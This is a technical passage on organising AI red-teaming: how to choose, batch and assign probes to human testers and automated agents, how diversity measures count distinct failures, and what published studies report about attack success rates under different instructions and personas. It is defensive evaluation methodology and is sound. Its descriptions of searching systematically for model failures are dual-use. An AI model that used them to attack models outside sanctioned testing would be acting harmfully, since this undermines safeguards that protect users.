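The first system recognizes ten digits in ten colors, which give 100 combinations. Martin and colleagues created known weaknesses by leaving every 7, every cyan digit, or ten random combinations out of the training data. The second system detects other aircraft from a plane. Three times of day, four levels of cloud, six backgrounds, four seasons and five kinds of weather give 1,440 combinations.

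A language model chooses the tests one at a time, and a separate Gaussian process for each category, such as digit or color, tracks the results. On a fixed share of the steps, ε, the Gaussian processes choose the test instead. Martin and colleagues compared ε = 0 with ε = 0.1.

The search worked best when the failures followed a pattern. It found a missing color or digit much more easily than ten random combinations. This fits the design, which uses separate surrogates for digit and color. These can learn that cyan fails or that 7 fails. They can't easily represent a model that fails on cyan 7s but not on other 7s or other cyan digits.

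On the aircraft detector, the search found many more failures with forced steps than without them. Martin and colleagues attribute this to disjoint failures, which the language model misses if it keeps following a pattern it has already found. That is plausible, but the paper describes the forced step inconsistently. According to the method section, the step tests the input most likely to fail, but according to the discussion of results, it tests the most uncertain input. Only the second would deliberately explore, so it isn't clear why the forced steps helped.

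Martin and colleagues also say that forced steps guarantee coverage of the whole input space. With ε = 0.1, covering all 1,440 combinations through forced steps alone would take 14,400 tests, ten times as many as trying each combination once, so a red team with a limited budget can't count on that guarantee.

They also let the language model choose when to consult the Gaussian processes, instead of overruling it. It consulted them often but found failures more slowly than with forced steps. One reason they give is that it could choose inputs it had already tested.

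### What the diversity measures count

Anyone can check which of the 1,440 labeled combinations a search has covered. No such list exists for prompts, so studies of language models measure variety indirectly.

Self-BLEU looks only at wording. Consider three questions:

- **Days:** How many days does the exhibition last?
- **Money:** How much money does the exhibition make?
- **Open:** For how long is the show open?

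The days and money questions ask for different things, but they share four of their seven words and two of six word pairs. Lee and colleagues' version of BLEU is the square root of the product of these two shares, which gives 44 out of 100. The days and open questions mean the same thing but share no word pairs, so their BLEU is 0. A search that rewords one failure a hundred times can therefore get an excellent Self-BLEU, particularly if it also uses word overlap to choose its prompts, as Bayesian Red Teaming does.

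Huang and colleagues measure variety in meaning with a determinant:

D = (1/n) · ln det(K + εI)

Here K is the table of cosine similarities between n embeddings, I is the identity matrix, and ε is now a constant, 0.000001, that keeps the logarithm finite. They then rescale D to run from 0 to 1. D is very sensitive to duplicates. Among 100 otherwise unrelated prompts, one exact copy lowers D as much as raising every pair's similarity from 0 to about 0.15 would.

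They compute D from 100 questions, but unguided generation made the target model fail on only 7.3% of the math questions, so even ten runs would yield about 73 failures. D therefore appears to include questions that the model answered correctly. If so, it measures the variety of the tests rather than of the failures.

Topic entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log T

where pᵢ is the share of questions in topic i and T is the number of topics. It is 100% for an even spread and 0% if everything falls in one topic. If T counts only the topics that a search reached, the measure can reward narrow searches. Two topics with 50 failures each score 100%, while ten topics score only 73% if one has 55 failures and the others have 5 each. *ASPIRE* (2026), a system for red-teaming AI agents, also reports the Gini–Simpson index, which is the probability that two failures picked at random belong to different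 categories. That index is 0.50 for the two topics and 0.68 for the ten, so it ranks the broader search higher.

The overall diversity score that Huang and colleagues use combines two of these measures:

diversity = 0.5 · H + 0.5 · min(D/2, 1)

The rescaled D is at most 1, so the total can't exceed 0.75, yet they say 0.90 or more indicates highly distinct failures. The level-set rule's score of 0.54 on the StrategyQA pool, reported earlier, is therefore less worrying than it looked.

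The Vendi score comes closest to a count. It starts from the same table of similarities K, divides it by n, and takes the eigenvalues ρᵢ of the result, which add up to 1:

Vendi = exp(−Σ ρᵢ ln ρᵢ)

The score is 1 if all the prompts are identical and n if they have nothing in common. The table compares three invented sets of 100 failures. In the first two, prompts from the same region have identical embeddings and prompts from different regions have a similarity of 0. In the third, every pair has a similarity of 0.5. The entropy column assumes five topics that match the regions exactly, and D is shown before rescaling.

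| Set of 100 failures | Failure regions | Topic entropy | D | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five regions with 20 prompts each | 5 | 100% | −13.0 | 5.0 |
| Five regions with 96, 1, 1, 1 and 1 prompts | 5 | 14% | −13.1 | 1.3 |
| One broad region | 1 | 0% | −0.6 | 19.4 |

The Vendi score is exactly right for the first set. For the second, it is little more than one, because nearly all the failures come from the same region, and for the single broad region it is 19.4. The determinant does worse, ranking the broad region as by far the most diverse set. Entropy distinguishes the one region from the five, but only because the example assumes topics that match the regions. It also gives the second search a lower score for finding many copies of one failure in addition to the other four.

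None of these measures can count separate failure regions by itself. The Vendi score could if the similarity were close to 1 for failures with the same cause and close to 0 for all others, and each cause contributed about the same number of failures. But a team that knows which failures share a cause can count the causes directly.

*LLM-Based Robustness Testing of Microservice Applications* (2026) does this for ordinary software. It records whether each distinct failure was triggered at least once, so repeats don't count. Its list contains only failures that make the server return an error code, so it omits silent wrong answers. For a language model, a judge or a person would have to describe the cause of each failure and merge matching descriptions. Failures that the judge can't recognize would also be missing.

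Fixed categories are easier to count, but they can give false confidence. *VAST* (2026), which builds test scenarios for automated red-teamers, sorts its source material into nine broad types. It warns that neither having examples of all nine nor diversity statistics can prove that the tests exercise nine different security boundaries. A label describes what a tester meant to test, which may not be what caused the failure.

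### What a direct test would need

A direct test of local penalization would change only the batch rule and keep the pool, the embedding, the surrogate, the acquisition function and the first few probes the same. It would compare the original penalizer and the threshold version with the simplest rule, taking the prompts with the highest acquisition values, and with random filling, invented results and determinants. After each rule has chosen the same number of probes, people who don't know which rule chose which prompt would sort the failures by cause and count the causes.

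The test should include batches of 20, because with batches of two or three, most of the spread comes from feedback between rounds. It should also report L, M and the number of prompts inside a typical exclusion radius, because a test with a badly sized radius would be weak evidence for or against local penalization.

The test needs no new queries if every prompt in the pool already has a score, because a program can replay each search from the stored results. Huang and colleagues have published their code and data, which cover 1,603 StrategyQA questions and up to 16 models. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on 17.3% of the random picks, so people would have to sort roughly 280 failures by cause. The failures are wrong answers rather than unsafe ones, and each score is either 0 or 1, but a replay would show within days whether any batch rule finds more causes of failure than the others.

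It should also include a simpler competitor. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) look for distinct failures in robots and driving software without a Gaussian process. Their method first selects candidates in poorly covered areas, then drops those whose predicted severity is below a threshold. It divides the remaining candidates into as many clusters as there are places in the batch and tests the one closest to each cluster's center. One of their driving tasks describes each scenario with 384 numbers, as many as some text embeddings have.

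Parashar and colleagues report finding up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other active methods. Part of the gain may come from a stand-in that is easier to run than the real system, such as a simulator, which helps their method predict failures. Their clustering requires no Lipschitz constant or exclusion radius, which makes it attractive for text. But it always produces as many groups as the team asks for, so if all the likely failures lie in one region, 20 testers will each get a different part of that region.

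## Assigning probes to people and automated agents

However a team chooses a batch, the testers rarely all finish at the same time. Suppose four testers need 1, 1, 2 and 4 hours for their probes. If each round waits for the slowest tester, it lasts 4 hours, and the testers spend 8 of their combined 16 hours waiting. If each tester instead got a new probe on finishing and kept up the same pace, the four would complete 11 probes in those 4 hours (4, 4, 2 and 1) instead of 4.

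### Assigning work as testers become free

Asynchronous assignment gives each tester a new probe immediately. Local penalization needs only a small change for this: the penalties go around the probes still in progress. When one of k testers becomes free, the team adds the new score to the data, refits the surrogate and chooses

x = arg max g(α(x)) · φ(x; b₁) · … · φ(x; bₖ₋₁)

where b₁ to bₖ₋₁ are the probes that the other testers are working on. The finished probe no longer needs a penalty because the surrogate now includes its score.

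The drawback is that each choice uses less information. In an ordinary batch of four, the first probe is chosen with no results missing and the fourth with three missing, an average of 1.5. With asynchronous assignment, three results are always missing. Alvi and colleagues therefore wanted to know whether the method saves time but wastes probes.

Alvi and colleagues used test functions that return results instantly, so they gave each evaluation a random run time with a mean of 1, drawn from a half-normal distribution (a bell curve folded in half at zero). A batch of 4 would then take 1.84 on average, leaving workers idle 46% of the time, and a batch of 16 would take 2.60, leaving them idle 62% of the time. They repeated each search from 30 random starting points and compared results both by time and by number of evaluations.

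On the five-dimensional Ackley function, asynchronous assignment was faster for every method they compared. As the number of workers grew, it also clearly reduced the number of evaluations the penalty methods needed, but this was less evident for Kriging believer and Thompson sampling. They attribute the difference to the penalties in a full batch covering the current peaks of the acquisition function, which doesn't happen with Kriging believer and Thompson sampling because they don't use penalties. If this explanation is right, the saving in evaluations comes mostly from avoiding a weakness of penalization in large batches.

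They also tuned nine settings of an image classifier with four asynchronous workers. Final accuracy was 82.5% to 84.2% for four versions of penalization, 82.8% for Kriging believer and 81.2% for Thompson sampling. Differences this small could be due to chance.

In red-teaming, unlike in the simulation, the time a probe takes may depend on its result. A tester who finds a failure might stop after ten minutes, while one who finds nothing uses the full hour. If eight testers each have a 25% chance of finding a failure, the team might have two results after ten minutes, both of them failures. The surrogate would then overestimate how often the target model fails until the other results arrived. One solution is to have everyone report at fixed times, including those who have found nothing so far.

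### Testers move after they start

Local penalization treats a probe as a single point with a single score. But a human tester or an automated agent usually gets a brief, such as a topic and a type of user to imitate, and then tries many inputs. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise in which conversations with the target model averaged 16 turns. Two testers who start from different points can end up at the same failure.

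To see how much this matters in a simple model, suppose two testers search along a line. Each ends at a random offset from their starting point, with an average of zero and the standard deviation shown. Their work counts as duplicated if they end within 0.15 of each other.

| Standard deviation of movement | Chance of duplication, same start | Chance of duplication, starts 0.60 apart |
|---|---|---|
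| 0.1 | 71% | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 28% | 11% |
| 0.6 | 14% | 11% |

Starting testers at separate points prevents almost all duplication if they stay close to those points, but makes little difference if they wander far. Real testers follow up whatever seems to be working, so they are more likely to meet at a conspicuous failure than testers in this model, who move at random.

*TIDE* (2026) provides evidence of this from another kind of search, in which AI agents looked for hidden problems in a person's documents, emails and calendar. With GPT-5 mini, ten agents working separately scored 27 out of 100 at identifying the problems, while a single agent scored 48. *TIDE*'s proposed method, which runs in rounds and shows the agent everything found so far, scored 68. It also gives the agent templates for recognizing common problems, so the list of findings explains only part of the gain. The proposed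 method scored highest with all four models tested, although with one of them the separate agents beat the single one.

Sharing notes may not be enough to prevent duplicate work. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes two coding agents that built the same feature from the same starting code, then overlapped again on the next feature even though one had posted a note claiming it. In the researchers' own system, a coordinating agent gives each worker a specific experiment. Average progress fell in every comparison when the researchers removed these assignments. The coordinator used less than 0.6% of the tokens. This was software work, but a red team has the same reason to put one person or program in charge of assignments.

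The software that summarizes earlier results for the coordinator also separates experiments that brought no improvement from those that crashed. A red team should likewise separate tests that found no failure from tests that didn't run properly, because only the first kind is a reason to keep other testers away.

### What the penalty should surround

A team can place the penalty around different parts of a tester's search.

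| Penalty around | When the team knows it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The start | Before testing | The tester may move away |
| The whole path | During testing | A long search can block too much |
| The end point | After testing | It comes too late for testers already at work |
| A cell in a table of topics and user types | Before testing | Different cells can contain the same failure |

Penalizing the whole path prevents others from retracing it, but multiplying the penalizers makes the penalty too strong. If a tester tries 20 similar inputs and each has a penalizer of 0.9 at a nearby point, their product is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. Using only the lowest of the 20 penalizers gives 0.9.

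End points are the most informative for a team looking for different failures, because they show what each search found. The team should record each score at the input that produced it. If a tester starts with a question about travel and finds a failure about medicine, recording the failure under the travel question would send others to the wrong topic.

A coordinator can combine these choices by penalizing the starts when assigning work and replacing them with the end points when testers finish. With automated agents, a program can also move each penalty to the agent's latest prompt and redirect any agent that comes too close to another. Human testers could send a one-line update every half hour.

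Cells are easier for people to use than distances between embeddings. Suppose a table has two topics and two user types, with these estimated chances of finding a failure:

| | New user | Expert user |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Law | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The first tester gets medicine with a new user. The penalty could multiply an occupied cell's value by 0 and the values of cells that share its topic or user type by 0.6. That leaves 0.27 for medicine with an expert user, 0.21 for law with a new user and 0.30 for law with an expert user, so the second tester gets law with an expert user. The factor of 0.6 is a guess, which a team could improve by checking how often testers in related cells have found the same failure.

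Cells don't need an embedding or a Lipschitz constant. But their boundaries work only if testers stay inside them, and a tester who isn't allowed to report anything outside the assigned topic may ignore a serious failure. It is better to let testers follow an unexpected lead and then record what they find in the cell where it belongs.

### How instructions affect what testers find

The wording of a brief can matter as much as its topic. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a red team's makeup and instructions can significantly affect its results, including which risks it covers.

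Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that the instructions differed in 13 ways. They then took five sets of instructions written for human testers and had a language model adapt each one to three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. An AI attacker followed the resulting 45 versions against five target models, which produced 20,812 usable results. No people took part, so the study provides only indirect evidence about human testers.

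| Feature of the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Description of the harm: broad, medium, specific | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Length: short, medium, long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| Examples: with, without | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm: with, without | 15.1%, 18.7% |

The result for examples is uncertain because some of the five original texts had examples and others didn't, so another difference between the texts could explain the gap. The same applies to definitions. The researchers did vary the level of detail deliberately, but its effect depended on the kind of harm. More detail lowered the success rate for physical harm, while the most specific instructions did best for psychological harm.

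Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is largely a design decision, because instructions limit which harms an exercise can reveal. That is reasonable, but they measured the success rate, not the number of different failures. Examples might even raise the success rate while reducing the number of different failures, if testers copy them.

A badly worded brief can make a topic look safe in the surrogate. If the medicine brief has examples and the law brief doesn't, the team can't tell whether a difference in results comes from the topic or the examples. The safest approach is to use the same template for every cell and change only the topic and user type.

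User types have their own effects. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) gave an automated red-teamer descriptions of people to imitate and averaged the results over six target models. Their diversity score is 1 minus Self-BLEU, so it measures only variety in wording.

| Type of person | Success rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Two fixed experts | 21.0% and 25.7% | 0.553 and 0.580 |
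| Two fixed everyday users | 14.3% and 13.3% | 0.565 and 0.633 |
| Newly generated experts | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Newly generated everyday users | 16.0% | 0.670 |

The fixed experts found more failures but with less varied wording. Deng and colleagues attribute the lower variety to vocabulary that all the prompts for one person share. Each run used only one fixed description, however. A team would give its testers different descriptions, so its combined results could be more varied than any one tester's, though the experiment didn't measure this.

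They also watched 11 practitioners write their own descriptions. Ten of them based at least one on themselves, and participants were more reluctant to pursue harmful content when writing as "I" than when writing about a fictional person. The study was small and observational, but it suggests that whether a brief is written in the first person can affect how far a tester goes.

### Assigning conditions at random

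The best-documented assignment scheme for human testers is STAR, which Google DeepMind ran in January 2024. Its 225 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with one of the company's models. A program wrote their instructions, randomly choosing the rule to test, how hard to push, the kind of use to imitate and, for some rules, a demographic group. Testers chose the exact topic themselves.

Combining conditions at random lets researchers separate their effects afterward. Weidinger and colleagues found that race and gender together explained the model's failures better than the two did separately. They could not have learned this by testing each one alone.

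The instructions clearly steered testers toward the intended topics. When the researchers sorted conversations from STAR and two earlier exercises into 20 groups by meaning, the largest STAR groups were about gender bias, racism and medicine. But the STAR conversations weren't more spread out overall. The three largest groups contain 56% of the STAR conversations, compared with 52% and 43% for the two earlier exercises, which had more open instructions. The exercises also differed in their testers and target models, so this isn't a controlled comparison. It suggests that assigning conditions is a good way to direct testers to chosen areas, but doesn't necessarily help them cover more areas.

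Weidinger and colleagues kept the instructions to five conditions because people can keep track of only a limited number. They add that strict instructions may stop specialists from using their expertise, and suggest giving specialists the conditions as a starting point instead.

### Choosing instructions from earlier results

A random scheme keeps assigning conditions that never produce failures. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) replaced random choice with a method that learns. Each instruction to their automated red-teamer combines a request with a tactic, and about 672 million combinations are possible. Before each attempt, a program picks 500 combinations at random. A small neural network estimates each one's chance of success and the uncertainty of that estimate. The program uses Thompson sampling to choose one.

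One tested version favors exploring, and another favors combinations similar to earlier successes. The results come from 10,000 attempts against Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from 2024.

| Method | Successes | Different requests that succeeded | Average similarity between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 876 | 864 | 0.146 |
| Exploring version | 1,552 | 1,321 | 0.152 |
| Success-seeking version | 4,500 | 1,052 | 0.240 |

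The success-seeking version had almost three times as many successes as the exploring version, but with fewer different requests. The exploring version also had the largest number of different requests on the other two target models, so it is the better choice for a team that wants many different failures, at least if different requests lead to different failures. However, the success-seeking version was the most varied in tactics, using 2,933 different ones compared with 1,414 for the exploring version.

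Zymet and colleagues did not test how well the method spreads out several agents working at once. If each agent gets its own 500 combinations, two agents will almost never receive the same one but could still receive very similar ones. A coordinator could add a penalty around the combinations already in use.

### When two testers should cover the same ground

Spreading testers across topics usually finds more failures at first. Suppose each topic has a 30% chance of containing a failure, and each tester assigned to that topic has a 50% chance of finding the failure if it exists. Four testers on four topics find failures in 0.6 topics on average, while two testers on each of two topics find them in 0.45.

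This changes when some topics look much more promising than others. Let P be the chance that an assigned topic contains a failure, P′ the chance for an unassigned one, and d the chance that a tester finds a failure that is there. While the first tester is still working, a second tester on the same topic is the better choice if

P(1 − d) > P′

With d = 0.5, the assigned topic has to be more than twice as likely to contain a failure. If failures are hard to find and d = 0.1, it has to be only about 11% more likely. So overlap makes more sense against a well-defended model, where one tester's lack of success is weak evidence that a topic contains no failures.

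Skill matters for the same reason. Suppose a topic has a 30% chance of containing a failure. If a tester who would find it 80% of the time finds nothing, the chance drops to 8%. If the tester would find it only 20% of the time, the chance is still 26%. A beginner's unsuccessful probe should therefore create a much weaker penalty than an expert's. In Gray Swan's competition, only about a quarter of the participants succeeded at all, so differences this large are realistic.

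To estimate these differences, the team needs several testers to work on the same briefs. If only the best tester gets medical briefs, the surrogate may attribute that tester's skill to the topic. Rotating topics among testers also helps.

The calculation assumes that testers miss failures independently. Two people with the same background and brief may overlook the same thing, so a second attempt adds less than calculated. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) similarly notes that repeating a whole exercise doesn't necessarily increase coverage if the team recruits its testers the same way. For planned overlap, it makes sense to pair people with different expertise, or a person with an automated agent.

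Checking judgments takes less work, because a second person can read a transcript without repeating the test. In STAR, two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale. If their ratings differed by two or more points, a third person read their reasons and added another rating. Agreement was moderate, at 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some disagreement arose because the instructions were unclear, for example about whether a harmful stereotype in a fictional story broke the rules.

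Ratings also depended on who gave them. For conversations about hate speech and stereotypes, raters from the targeted group thought the model had broken the rule 45% of the time. For other raters, Weidinger and colleagues give 30% in the text and 39% in a table, but the same table shows 41% for each of the two rules, so the combined figure should also be about 41%. They found no significant difference in success between testers from the targeted group and other testers. A team with few people from that group might therefore use them as raters first.

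A small sample of transcripts rated by two people is enough for a rough check of their agreement. If the two raters agree on 80% of all transcripts, a sample of 50 will usually give an estimate within 11 percentage points of that. With only 10 transcripts, the margin is about 25 points.

Repeated probes are easy to neglect. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming inside organizations, reports that testers often feel encouraged to find something new instead of thoroughly testing known weaknesses. A local penalizer also favors probes unlike those already chosen, and if it reaches zero at a chosen probe, the batch rule will never assign that probe twice. The coordinator therefore has to reserve places for repeats, perhaps four in a batch of 20, before running the batch rule on the rest.
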